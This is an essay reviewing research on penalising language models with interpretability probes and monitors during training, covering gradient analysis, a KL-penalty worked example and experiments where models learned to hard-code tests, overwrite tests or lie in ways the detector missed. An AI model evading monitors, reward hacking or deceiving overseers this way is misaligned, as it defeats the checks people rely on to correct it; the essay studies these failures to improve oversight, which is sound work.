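Nanda's most useful argument is that whether training breaks an intervention depends on what other ways the model has to do well on its task. Gradient descent tends to find the solution that is easiest to reach. If the model can do well only by getting round the intervention, the intervention has to withstand all the pressure that training applies. If the model can also do well in a way that developers want, the intervention only has to make the unwanted solution harder to reach than the wanted one.

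As a rough formula, training should reach the wanted solution first when

effort(unwanted) + effort(getting round the intervention) > effort(wanted)

Suppose the unwanted solution takes 10 units of change to the weights and the wanted one takes 12. An intervention that takes 3 more units to get around is enough, because the unwanted solution then takes 13. If the wanted solution takes 100 units, getting around the intervention has to take more than 90. If there is no wanted solution, an intervention will last only if training can't get around it.

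Emergent misalignment is a favourable case. When researchers train a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, it sometimes starts to behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. Both "write insecure code" and "be malicious" fit the training examples. If developers remove the direction for malice during training, the model can still fit the examples by learning only the narrow fault. Nanda helped develop one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, and reports that it seems to work to some extent. The cat example from the previous section is an unfavourable case, because the model can't predict text about cats without representing cats somehow.

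Reward hacking can be either case. If a model can solve a programming problem honestly, it has an acceptable way to earn the reward. If the problem is too hard for it, cheating is the only way to earn the reward, and the probe has to withstand the full pressure of training. Frontier companies train on problems near the limit of what their models can do, where Nanda's principle is least reassuring. No one can yet measure these efforts in advance, so developers have to run the training to find out which case they are in.

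The principle also describes which solution training reaches first, and training may not stop there. If hidden cheating earns more reward than honest work, a model that has learned to be honest can still move towards cheating later.

Work on the chain of thought gives this view some support. Kaufmann and colleagues, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, sorted training rewards by whether the part that scored the reasoning conflicted with the part that scored the output. They predicted that only conflicting rewards would make the reasoning less informative to a monitor. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did this and were also difficult for models to satisfy.

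### Goodfire's "intentional design"

Goodfire has built a research programme on the same principle. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, complains that developers cannot steer a model during training and can only evaluate it afterwards, adjust the set-up and train again. He proposes that they inspect what each training example would teach a model and choose which of those lessons it learns.

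His illustration is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make a model better at arithmetic and would also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of directions chosen from a large stock. Researchers label each direction by the kind of text that activates it. The effect of a text on one direction is then

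average over tokens of a × (f·g)

where f is the direction, a is how active it is at a given token, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there. Suppose that at one token g is (−2, −1). If the arithmetic direction is (1, 0) with activity 3, its score is −6. If the pirate direction is (0, 1) with activity 2, its score is −2. A negative score means that strengthening the direction would lower the loss, so ordinary training would strengthen both.

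McGrath writes that deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because training on the text still rewards pirate talk, so the model finds another way to represent it. He calls this fighting gradient descent and says that other algorithms avoid it. Goodfire draws on several methods, including preventative steering, in which developers add the unwanted direction to the activations during training. The added direction makes the model talk like a pirate without any change to its weights, so training puts little pressure on the weights to produce pirate talk. Developers remove the added direction after training, and the model is then supposed to stop talking like a pirate.

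McGrath imagines a language model with a written constitution making the choice for every example. He also thinks the method could turn a plain-language complaint, such as "stop talking like a pirate", directly into a change in the weights, which would give the model far more information than a single reward number.

The day after the essay appeared, Satya Benson asked in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) whether the company was properly managing the risks. Benson wrote that choosing among the parts of a gradient seemed structurally different from penalising bad thoughts. A commenter replied that the difference would matter only if researchers could correctly interpret every part. Because they can't, the commenter argued, the selection pressure would move into the parts they don't understand. Another commenter compared the proposal to a clever design for a perpetual motion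 machine, but admitted that this wasn't a strong argument.

The objection about uninterpreted parts is a good one, but it depends on there still being pressure to learn the unwanted lesson. Preventative steering is meant to remove that pressure, and if it succeeds, little is left to move elsewhere. If the unwanted behaviour keeps earning reward, as successful cheating does, the commenter is probably right. The pirate example, in which nobody gains from the unwanted habit, therefore makes the programme look easier than it would be for reward hacking.

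McGrath acknowledges the problem of keeping a detector held out, and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to use little compute because developers run them constantly, whereas a final audit can use slow and thorough ones, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. He adds that most successful tools so far share assumptions about how networks represent things, which limits how independent they can be. His stated position on frontier use is close to Nanda's, since he calls every solution to the problem hypothetical and says that any of them would need extensive testing before anyone used it in a frontier training run.

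Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The company published *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* on the same day as McGrath's essay, announcing $150 million of new investment at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It described intentional design as the first pillar of its work and said it partners with teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems".

A critic commenting on Nanda's essay inferred that Goodfire planned to sell such training to frontier companies, and couldn't see where else investors expected their profits to come from. Nanda doubted it, arguing that there are only about five possible customers and that none would pay much more than the cost of rediscovering the method, which he estimated at $25 million at most. He thought companies that adapt open models were a more likely market. The critic was relieved but wanted to see who the customers turned out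 to be.

The criticism returned in July, when Goodfire announced a private trial of its training platform, Silico, and used it to reproduce its earlier work with probe rewards. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* responded that developers shouldn't rule out any proxy in advance, but should know how closely the proxies they train on correlate with the ones they keep for evaluation.

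### The difficulty of editing goals directly

If training on outputs can't control what happens inside a model, developers might try editing the model's goals instead of training it. In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, williawa argues that this is too hard, and that developers who want to change internals will have to do it through training, typically by including the activity of relevant concepts in the reward. To edit the goals, developers would have to find where the model represents them, then connect them to its concept of "good", along with "not deception" and "not reward hacking". Discovering that a certain direction is active when the model cheats is already difficult, but it is much easier than rewriting a goal, because it requires only a reliable correlation and not an understanding of how the rest of the network uses that goal.

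John Wentworth has proposed editing a network's internals directly, using a method called retargeting the search. It assumes that a capable network contains a general process for finding ways to reach a goal, and that researchers could redirect this process to a different goal. He also expects different minds to converge on many of the same concepts, so the network would already represent a suitable goal in a form researchers could learn to recognise.

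In a 2023 passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of makeshift parts, with no separate goal that the rest of the system pursues. This prediction supports williawa's pessimism about surgery, but it also weakens the case for probes, because a probe cannot read a network's goal if the network has no single representation of it. Williawa's method would then be limited to particular behaviours such as reward hacking, for which a network may well have a recognisable direction.

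Williawa's argument also works by elimination, so it is weaker if its list of alternatives is incomplete. The April essay describes alternatives it leaves out. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model associates it with the request and is less likely to adopt it as a general habit. Developers can also train a model to act as though it had a written constitution in front of it. Neither method requires a detector or access to the model's internals. Both still leave the internal process unspecified, which was williawa's original complaint, but they may be good enough.

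### Several detectors at once

The April essay comes closest to arguing for practical use. Every detector misses some misbehaviour, but honest behaviour can pass all of them. If developers train on several detectors with different weaknesses, a misbehaving model has to find misbehaviour that all of them miss, and honesty may be easier to learn than that.

Suppose that, early in training, 1,000 successful answers include 100 honest ones and 900 that cheat, and that each detector misses 10% of the cheating and never flags an honest answer. With one detector in the reward, 90 cheating answers go unpenalized, almost as many as the honest ones. A second detector with unrelated weaknesses reduces the 90 to 9, and a third reduces the 9 to about 1, so training would mostly reinforce honesty. But if the second detector misses half of what the first one missed, 45 cheating answers still go unpenalized.

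The essay's best evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which a model's reasoning helped it get past a monitor of its outputs or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both together. The essay also cites Josh Levy's criticism of the OpenAI experiment that prompted Mowshowitz to write his rule. OpenAI monitored the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could keep cheating as long as it changed its written reasoning. Levy suggests that if OpenAI had monitored both, the model might have found it easier to solve the problems honestly. This is a plausible conjecture, but OpenAI didn't run that experiment.

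The essay also suggests that, with enough diversity, developers might train on all their detectors and keep none for evaluation. A commenter objected that developers should give up the held-out test only in a desperate emergency. The author replied that parents don't usually avoid teaching their children how to behave in some situations just to test them there later, but conceded that perhaps parents should do this more. The commenter's argument is stronger. In the example above, the one answer in 1,000 that escapes all three detectors still earns its full reward. If cheating succeeds more reliably than honest work, long training could make such answers common, and none of the three detectors would reveal the change.

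The author favours training away careless work and reward hacking more than training away scheming, and thinks developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it at all. The same commenter worries about this split when the detector is a chain-of-thought monitor. Developers would keep training on the monitor to fix everyday faults in their products, and it could then stop giving them legible evidence when a model really was scheming.

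## Does a probe reward push a language model to hide?

The argument against training on probes depends on the assumption that training favours whatever lowers the probe's score. Training can lower the score by changing which answers the model gives or by changing the activations behind them. Putting the probe in the reward mainly changes the answers, while putting it in the loss changes the activations.

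Suppose developers penalise a model's probe score while it learns a task. Let y be an answer, R(y) its task reward, h(y) the model's activations as it writes the answer, and s the probe's score. A number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is then to maximise

J = E[R(y) − λ s(h(y))]

where E means the average over the answers the model might give, with likelier answers counting for more.

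### The two terms of the gradient

The model's weights affect this average twice. They determine how likely each answer is, and they determine the activations that go with it. The product rule of calculus therefore gives a gradient with two terms:

∇J = E[(R(y) − λ s(h(y))) ∇ log π(y)] − λ E[∇s(h(y))]

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the general version of this formula.

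The first term reweights the model's answers, using the policy gradient from the first section with the penalty subtracted from the reward. Suppose a model gives four answers to a programming problem, with λ = 1. An honest answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. A cheating answer gets 1 − 1 = 0 if the probe flags it and 1 if the probe misses it. The average reward is 0.5, so training makes the honest success and the undetected cheat more likely, by equal amounts.

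The second term leaves the text alone and changes the activations in whatever way lowers the score.

Training uses the second term when developers add a probe's score to the loss. Standard policy gradients drop it because the training software computes the reward after the model has finished its answer and treats the reward as a constant. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) proves this in an appendix for policy gradients whose reward is a single number, which include all the reinforcement learning methods now in wide use for language models. The proof would not cover an algorithm that differentiated its reward.

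A gradient that passes through the probe pushes the activations directly toward a better score, while a policy gradient affects them only indirectly, by reinforcing answers that happen to score well.

A comment on *No, detached linear probes won't save us*, an essay that plays down this distinction, explains why it matters. Suppose the first two neurons of the three-neuron cat model from the first section trade places, along with all their connections. The model writes the same text, but its average activations for cats change from (0.8, 0, 0.35) to (0, 0.8, 0.35), and the cat probe's score drops from 0.97 to 0.06. In a real language model, such a change can happen gradually, as a rotation of the activations that later layers compensate for. A gradient through the probe can favour each small step of this rotation. The rotation doesn't change the probability of any answer, so ∇ log π has no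 component in that direction and a policy gradient can't favour it.

The explanation in *The Story So Far*, that a penalised model stores "cat" somewhere else, therefore fits a probe in the loss better than one in the reward. With a probe in the reward, the concept may still move, but no part of the update directs it to a new location.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as Goodfire does, removes the second term. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same setup to train a model that writes practice tasks.

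### How a model can still get past the probe

A probe reward can still encourage hiding indirectly, because what a model writes affects its later activations. A model might write that hard-coding the expected outputs is a sensible engineering decision, and then do it. Its activations may then resemble those of a model doing honest work. If a sampled answer like this earns a high reward, training will reinforce it.

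Taufeeque and colleagues call this an obfuscated policy, meaning that the model has learned to misbehave in text that does not trigger the probe, even when another copy of the model reads it. Obfuscated activations are internal states that represent misbehaviour in a form the probe no longer recognises. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving the trained model's text to the original model and comparing the probe's scores on both models. If a cheating answer scores 0.1 on both, the text gets past the probe. If it scores 0.9 on the original and 0.1 on the trained model, the activations have changed.

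The model's activations may have changed for reasons unrelated to the probe. Representation drift is any change during training in how a model represents a concept, whatever the cause, and Taufeeque and colleagues observed it even when training involved no probe. Drift can produce obfuscated activations by accident. A probe in the reward may then make the obfuscation worse, because cheating that the probe no longer detects earns its full reward and becomes more common.

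Williawa expects indirect pressure to do much more good than harm. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives the example of 32 answers early in training, of which an accurate probe flags 16 as reward hacking. Training reinforces the other 16, nearly all of which are honest. If real differences in reward hacking account for 99% of the variation in the score and probe errors for 1%, and the model can learn to hack less about as easily as it can learn to exploit the errors, training should reduce the hacking much faster than it degrades the probe. By contrast, Williawa expects a probe in the loss to fail, because gradient descent can rotate one direction a little much more easily than it can remove a complicated behaviour spread across the network.

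The argument about the 32 answers is based only on how many unflagged answers are honest. The reward for each kind of answer also matters, because undetected cheating can start out rare and still become the model's usual behavior if it earns more reward than honest work.

### A worked example

The KL penalty limits how far this can go. If training maximises the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best possible probabilities are

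π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. To use the formula, multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines: setting the derivative to zero gives log π = log π₀ + r/β + a constant. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that this optimum is unique and notes that physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution.

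Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are initially honest, 69% are cheating that the probe flags, and 1% are cheating that the probe misses. The reward is 0.6 for honest work, 1 − λ for flagged cheating and 1 for unflagged cheating. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, multiplying each starting share by e^(reward/β) gives 0.30 × e⁶ ≈ 121, 0.69 × e⁰ = 0.69 and 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220. Dividing each product by their total gives the third row of the table.

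| β | λ | Honest work | Flagged cheating | Unflagged cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.8% | 97.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 35.4% | 0.2% | 64.4% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 35.5% | 0.0% | 64.5% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 16.1% | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56.6% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 92.0% | 1.2% | 6.8% |

With the weaker KL penalty (β = 0.1), the model does honest work 35% of the time when the probe is part of the reward, compared with less than 1% when it isn't. But the probe becomes a badly misleading measure of cheating. During training, the share of answers it flags falls from 69% to 0.2%, while the true rate of cheating falls only from 70% to 65%.

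Raising λ from 1 to 3 makes almost no difference at β = 0.1, because flagged cheating has already nearly disappeared. The ratio of unflagged cheating to honest work is

(0.01/0.30) × exp(0.4/β)

and λ doesn't appear in it. The 0.4 is the extra reward for cheating undetected. At β = 0.1 the ratio is about 1.8, and at β = 0.5 it is about 0.07. Honest work comes out ahead of unflagged cheating only if β is above roughly 0.12.

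A stronger KL penalty alone is not enough either, because it also keeps the model close to its original rate of flagged cheating. At β = 0.5 and λ = 1, flagged cheating still makes up 39% of answers. Developers have to raise both β and λ. If they raise β without limit and λ faster still, the honest share approaches 30/31, or about 97%. This is the honest share of the starting model's unflagged answers, so even the best settings do no better than discarding that model's flagged answers.

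At the other extreme, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the probabilities concentrate on the highest-reward answers that the starting model could produce at all. In this example, those are the undetected cheats. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models how a policy changes when its rewards are sometimes wrong, has a similar result: any KL penalty above zero keeps the policy from becoming entirely bad, but a weak enough penalty can leave it arbitrarily close.

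### What the example leaves out

The example gives every honest answer the same reward of 0.6, which suits problems where the model can't tell in advance whether an honest answer will pass. If it can learn which honest answers pass, those earn 1, the same as undetected cheating. Suppose 60% of the honest answers pass, making up 18% of all answers at the start. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the honest share then ends near 95% instead of 35%. Making the model better at honest work can therefore help as much as a stronger KL penalty.

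The probe in the example also never flags honest work. A real probe would, and a large λ would then discourage honest work that resembles cheating. A strong KL penalty has a drawback that the table doesn't include. It limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, so the model may not learn the task.

Drift could matter more than any of this. If it stopped the probe from flagging a tenth of the cheating it now flags, unflagged cheating would start at 7.9% of answers instead of 1%. With the best settings in the table (β = 0.5 and λ = 3), the honest share would then drop from 92% to 63%. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model would prevent this, because the copy's activations for a given text never change.

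The value of β can also be misleading, because developers sometimes replace the reference model with the newly trained one and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates that solving the problem k times in a row this way is equivalent to dividing β by k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would therefore end where β = 0.1 does, with unflagged cheating at about 64%. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the score that the models trained on, but their true reward was significantly higher when the reference model was replaced than when β was lowered. Actual training may therefore go better than the formula implies.

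The outcome may also be worse, because the formula describes an optimum that a real network may be unable to reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such a network tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs when β is small. A model trained at β = 0.1 might use a single way of cheating almost every time, instead of the 64–35 split in the table.

### Whether dropping the gradient only slows the problem down

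*No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that moving the probe from the loss to the reward only replaces a fast optimiser with a slower one. Reinforcement learning is designed to optimise things that have no usable gradient, so it can find lies that the probe misses even without a gradient through the probe. The slower pace also has a drawback, because detected lies disappear more slowly too, so the model has more time to come across undetected ones. The essay adds that the experiments in *The Obfuscation Atlas* look good because they involved very little reinforcement learning.

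The essay's most persuasive point is that reinforcement learning can find very rare answers. Suppose only one answer in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses. If that were too rare for reinforcement learning to find, the essay argues, then a model without such training could produce, within 10,000 tries, whatever new mathematics the trained model gets on its first attempt.

In the worked example, with β = 0.1 and λ = 1, lowering the probe's miss rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 reduces unflagged cheating from 64% to 1.8%, but halving β to 0.05 brings it back up to about 50%. A better probe therefore lets developers train harder before unflagged cheating becomes common. Training would still encounter the rare answers that the probe misses, about once every three steps if it sampled 3,200 answers per step.

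A small experiment also supports the essay's warning. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) rewarded a half-billion-parameter model using a probe that recognised correct arithmetic almost perfectly. The model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points as it learned stylistic features that the probe associated with correct answers.

But the essay goes too far when it treats a model's activations as just another part of its policy. Its author replied to critics that activations both cause a model's outputs and result from earlier ones, so training would obfuscate them anyway. Activations will certainly change along with the text, but the rotation example shows that they can also change while the text stays the same, and policy gradients do not push for that kind of change. As one commenter wrote, the two methods fail in qualitatively different ways.

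### Which kind of pressure does more damage

Neel Nanda and a commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* disagreed about whether it is worse to put a probe in the reward or to train on gradients through it. Nanda was less concerned about using the probe in the reward, though he thought this could still break it. The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse, because a model would quickly learn to think in ways that don't trigger the probe and this would generalise to other probes. The commenter expected that training on gradients through one probe would most likely break only that probe.

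The commenter's guess has a plausible mechanism. Direct pressure favours the smallest change that lowers the probe's score. Since Boxo and colleagues found dozens of directions that encode deception, moving the activations away from one of them may leave the others usable. Indirect pressure provides no information about which direction the probe uses. It reinforces text that makes the model's internal state resemble its state during honest work, and such text may well get past any probe fitted to similar examples.

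On the other hand, an obfuscated policy appears in the text, where a person or another model may notice it. The KL penalty also discourages contrived justifications for cheating. Neither safeguard applies to a rotation of the activations. The text stays the same, and the rotation doesn't increase the KL penalty, which compares only output probabilities.

Researchers could test the commenter's guess by training two copies of a model against the same probe, one by backpropagating through the probe and the other by including the probe's score in the reward, until both copies trigger it equally rarely. They would then compare how much of each copy's remaining misbehaviour other probes can detect, including probes fitted to different examples and at different layers.

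## Experiments that penalise detected deception or cheating

In several experiments since 2025, researchers have lowered a language model's reward when a probe detected deception or cheating. Some of the models became honest, while others learned to lie or cheat in ways the probe missed. Much of the difference seems to come from the kind of mistakes the probe makes, the size of the penalties and the reward for honest work.

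### A coding task that rewards hard-coded answers

Taufeeque and colleagues tested probe penalties in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which also contains the gradient proof from the previous section. They asked models to write short Python functions and showed them the test case that would decide the reward. Suppose the task is to add up a list, and the test checks that [1, 2, 3] gives 6. A model can write a function that adds up any list, or hard-code the answer by always returning 6. The researchers also penalised long answers, so hard-coding got the highest reward.

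They then subtracted a deception probe's score, multiplied by a coefficient, from the reward. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this type of probe works. After the model answers, the training software appends a question about whether the answer was truthful, followed by the word "Yes", and the probe scores the model's activations at that word.

Training produced honest models in some runs and obfuscated policies in others. Raising the KL penalty and the probe penalty made honest models much more likely, which agrees with the worked example in the previous section. With both penalties high enough, the honest models passed the tests as often as models that had no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models in the study.

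With weaker penalties, the probe's score could become misleading. By the end of training, obfuscated policies often scored lower than honest ones, so a developer who picked the finished model with the lowest score might well have chosen one that cheated.

### Probes that fail without any penalty

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained models on this task with no probe in the reward, and tested them with general deception probes fitted to examples from other subjects. Before training, these probes separated hard-coded answers from honest ones with an AUC of about 0.99. After training, their AUC was between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. But a new probe fitted to answers from the coding task itself reached an AUC of 1.00.

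The activations therefore still contained a difference between hard-coded and honest answers that a linear probe could find, but that difference no longer lay along the direction for deception in general. A likely explanation is that the models had stopped representing hard-coding as deceptive. The share of responses that endorsed hard-coding rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% after it. An ordinary rotation of the deception direction doesn't explain the change, because general probes fitted after training failed too. If the models had stopped representing hard-coding as deceptive, the general probes were in a sense still accurate, but they had become useless for catching this kind of cheating.

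Critics of training on probes can't assume that a probe will keep working just because developers kept it out of training. The fresh probe offers defenders little reassurance, because fitting it required labelled examples of hard-coding. Its AUC of 1.00 may also be weak evidence that it detects dishonesty, since a function that returns a constant looks different from one that does a calculation, and a probe fitted to this task can rely on that difference alone.

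A probe can keep working despite drift. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on logic problems and rewarded it for bluffing. The model's honesty collapsed, but a linear probe fitted before training could still read the correct answer from its activations.

### How many lies the detector has to catch

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a setting designed so that lying is rewarded most. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the model assists users of a phone app, and its log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies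 it.

Their lie detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the data. They valued a lie that the detector missed at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a lie that it caught at −1. These values represent the preferences of human raters who like a pleasing lie better than the truth unless an alarm makes somebody check it.

Suppose the detector catches a share t of lies. A model that lies without regard to the detector then earns on average

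2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying earns more on average than the 1 for telling the truth only if t is below one third. If a model couldn't tell which lies the detector would catch, a detector that caught 60% of them should have been enough to discourage lying, because lying would earn 0.2 on average. In the experiments, models trained by policy gradient lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed.

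When the detector caught more than 90% of lies, the models mostly told the truth. A model trained with a detector that caught 95% lied in 8% of its answers. This was partly because the detector influenced only the labels, from which a separate reward model learned which answers to reward. With a very sensitive detector, the labels contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to recognise them. When Cundy and Gleave used a better-informed reward model, trained on the exact values, honesty required a more sensitive detector. A developer with more data or a stronger reward model might therefore need a better detector than these figures suggest.

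The KL penalty mattered most for mediocre detectors. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening the penalty pushed the lying rate towards zero. When the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At β = 0.001, nearly every answer followed the same vague template. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, changing β had much less effect.

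The reference model in these experiments was mostly honest. A KL penalty towards a model that already lied would presumably have preserved the lying. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that such strong penalties are practical for frontier models, since developers have been using lower and lower values of β to train reasoning models.

### Training on the model's own answers

These experiments use GRPO, a policy-gradient method. It is on-policy, so the model learns from answers it has just produced. Whenever a lie gets past the detector, the update makes similar lies more likely.

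Cundy and Gleave compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), an off-policy method that learns from a fixed collection of preferred and rejected answers. Models trained with DPO lied in under 25% of answers at realistic detector settings, and changing the KL penalty made no significant difference. As the detector got worse, lies were labelled as preferred somewhat more often, and the models learned from those labels, so their lying rate rose gradually. But they saw only one pair of answers per question and never received a score for their own lies, so they had little opportunity to discover what the detector missed.

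Developers who choose this protection generally get less capable models than on-policy training would produce. DPO is therefore an incomplete answer for tasks such as programming, where much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting the model try things.

In the main version of the experiment, an alarm sends an answer to a careful human rater, who rewards it normally if it is truthful. A preliminary variant comes closer to an automatic penalty because any alarm lowers the reward, even if the answer is true. In this variant, the models were mostly honest when the detector caught 80–90% of lies, but lying increased again above 90%. A detector that catches that many lies also flags more truthful answers. Those false alarms may teach the reward model what the detector responds to, and the model being trained may then learn to avoid triggering it. Only a few runs support this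 finding, and one run accounted for much of the increase in lying.

### Mistakes that a model can learn

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a detector will work as a penalty. *Steering RL Training* gave Qwen3-4B a loophole that let it overwrite its own tests, and compared a probe penalty with a penalty from an artificial monitor, which used the true labels but flipped 10% of them at random. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet none of the three runs with a probe penalty learned to cheat. One of the three runs with the 90% accurate monitor did, and the average rate of cheating across those three runs was 15%.

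The rewards help to explain the failure. A correct solution earned 3 points, valid formatting earned 0.5, and an alarm subtracted 3. Cheating that the monitor caught 90% of the time therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, while an honest failure earned 0.5. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so it favoured cheating on problems that the model couldn't solve honestly. Any penalty above about 3.3 would have removed that advantage. *Steering RL Training* suggests 4, but warns that larger penalties also do more harm when the monitor flags answers that didn't cheat.

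It also speculates that the probe did better because it detected early signs of cheating, but three runs are too few to establish this. Some runs are evidence against it, including one in which the model still learned to cheat even though developers' software screened out flagged answers. In the runs that ended in cheating, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, which suggests that the model was learning to evade them.

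In November 2026 the same team published a larger study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which ran each setting ten times and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. This time, models trained with an ordinary probe penalty learned to cheat in most runs, and they ended up slightly worse at programming than before training. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as the probe or better, although the probe had been at least as accurate before training.

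Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the pattern of errors. If a monitor makes mistakes at random, a model can't learn which cheating answers will go undetected. A real probe consistently misses some kinds of cheating answers, so training can make them more common. The result reverses the ranking from 2025, but the earlier probe was trained on examples of the same sort of cheating, while the later one was trained on other tasks.

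Wong and colleagues also tried a probe fitted to cheating from three earlier training runs in the same environment. It suppressed cheating completely when they repeated those three runs and was also effective in seven new ones. This makes the 2025 result easier to believe. But they tested this probe on somewhat easier problems, which discourage cheating even without a probe.

In the new runs, the probe's score for the same text was on average 0.32 lower on the trained model than on the original model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three repeated runs showed no such shift. The probe had therefore lost some of its ability to detect cheating even in runs where cheating never became established, and a developer who looked only at the model's behaviour wouldn't have noticed.

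### Whether a penalty changes the activations

Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe penalty did not add to the drift that ordinary training causes. Wong and colleagues concluded the opposite. In their probe-penalty runs, the model first produced text that the probe did not flag. Its activations began to evade the probe only later, when cheating was already common.

Two further pieces of evidence suggest that the penalty contributed to the drift. Drift was larger when the penalty made up more of the total reward, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). It disappeared when the researchers screened out flagged answers instead of penalising them. In some of the screened runs, the model still learned to cheat, but through the text it wrote.

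This is consistent with the gradient proof, which rules out only direct gradient pressure on the activations. The probe ran on the model being trained rather than a frozen copy, so cheating earned more reward whenever drift in the activations kept the probe from detecting it.

The results may disagree because the tasks differed in difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues used simple programming problems that were easy to solve honestly. Qwen3-4B could initially solve only about 20% of the problems in Wong and colleagues' standard set, so it was much harder for the model to avoid the penalty honestly.

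### How large the penalty has to be

Jiang and colleagues obtained the most favourable results with a probe penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, allowing up to three tries at each, and told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. It could edit both the solution and the tests. Their probe averaged the eight highest token scores in the model's answer, and they fitted it to both successful and failed attempts at cheating. A probe fitted only to successful cheating often gave failed attempts low scores, so a penalty based on it would have missed much of the attempted cheating.

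Without a penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the tests were cheating. With a penalty coefficient λ of 2 or 10, 1–5% were, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. Only 16–17% of attempts also passed a set of hidden tests, so some of these honest solutions were still wrong.

Smaller penalties worked badly. At λ = 1, about 30% of passing solutions in one version of the experiment were cheating, and at λ = 0.5 the penalty had almost no effect. A passing solution earned 1 point before the penalty, so at λ = 1 a cheating solution with a probe score of 1 earned 0, the same as an honest failure. At λ = 10, a cheating solution earned more than 0 only if the model deceived the probe well enough to get a score below 0.1.

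That may explain why the method worked even with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, where cheating made up 2.8% of passing solutions. The amount of training may matter too. The main runs lasted 120 steps with eight attempts each, or 960 attempts, while Wong and colleagues' runs used about 102,000 answers, over a hundred times as many. Jiang and colleagues continued some runs to 360 steps and the strong penalty still worked, but that is still a small amount of reinforcement learning.

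A control experiment showed that evasion was possible in this setting. The researchers replaced the probe with a classifier based on the words in the model's files. By step 240, the classifier's AUC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. The activation probe, which they had kept out of that run, still flagged 96% of the cheating.

Strong penalties can also stop a model from solving the task. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the model kept cheating under light penalties and incurred them, without needing to evade the probe. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating more often. But when the penalty rose continuously with the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. The model had learned to lower the probe's score instead of solving the task.

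### Whether honest work pays

Bottman and Oblomkov didn't use a probe penalty, but they measured how profitable honesty has to be for reinforcement learning to preserve it. In one task, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it answers that the program is buggy and gives an input that reveals the bug, a test can confirm this and the model earns r. If it calls the program correct, it earns b without any check, even when the program has a bug. Let p be the probability that its attempt to reveal a bug succeeds. Honest work on a buggy program then earns pr on average, so honesty should win when

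pr/b > 1

One of the models had p = 0.735. With r = 1 and b = 0.5, the ratio is 1.47, so the model should remain honest. Across seven combinations of models and tasks, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty, although some temporarily shifted towards bluffing.

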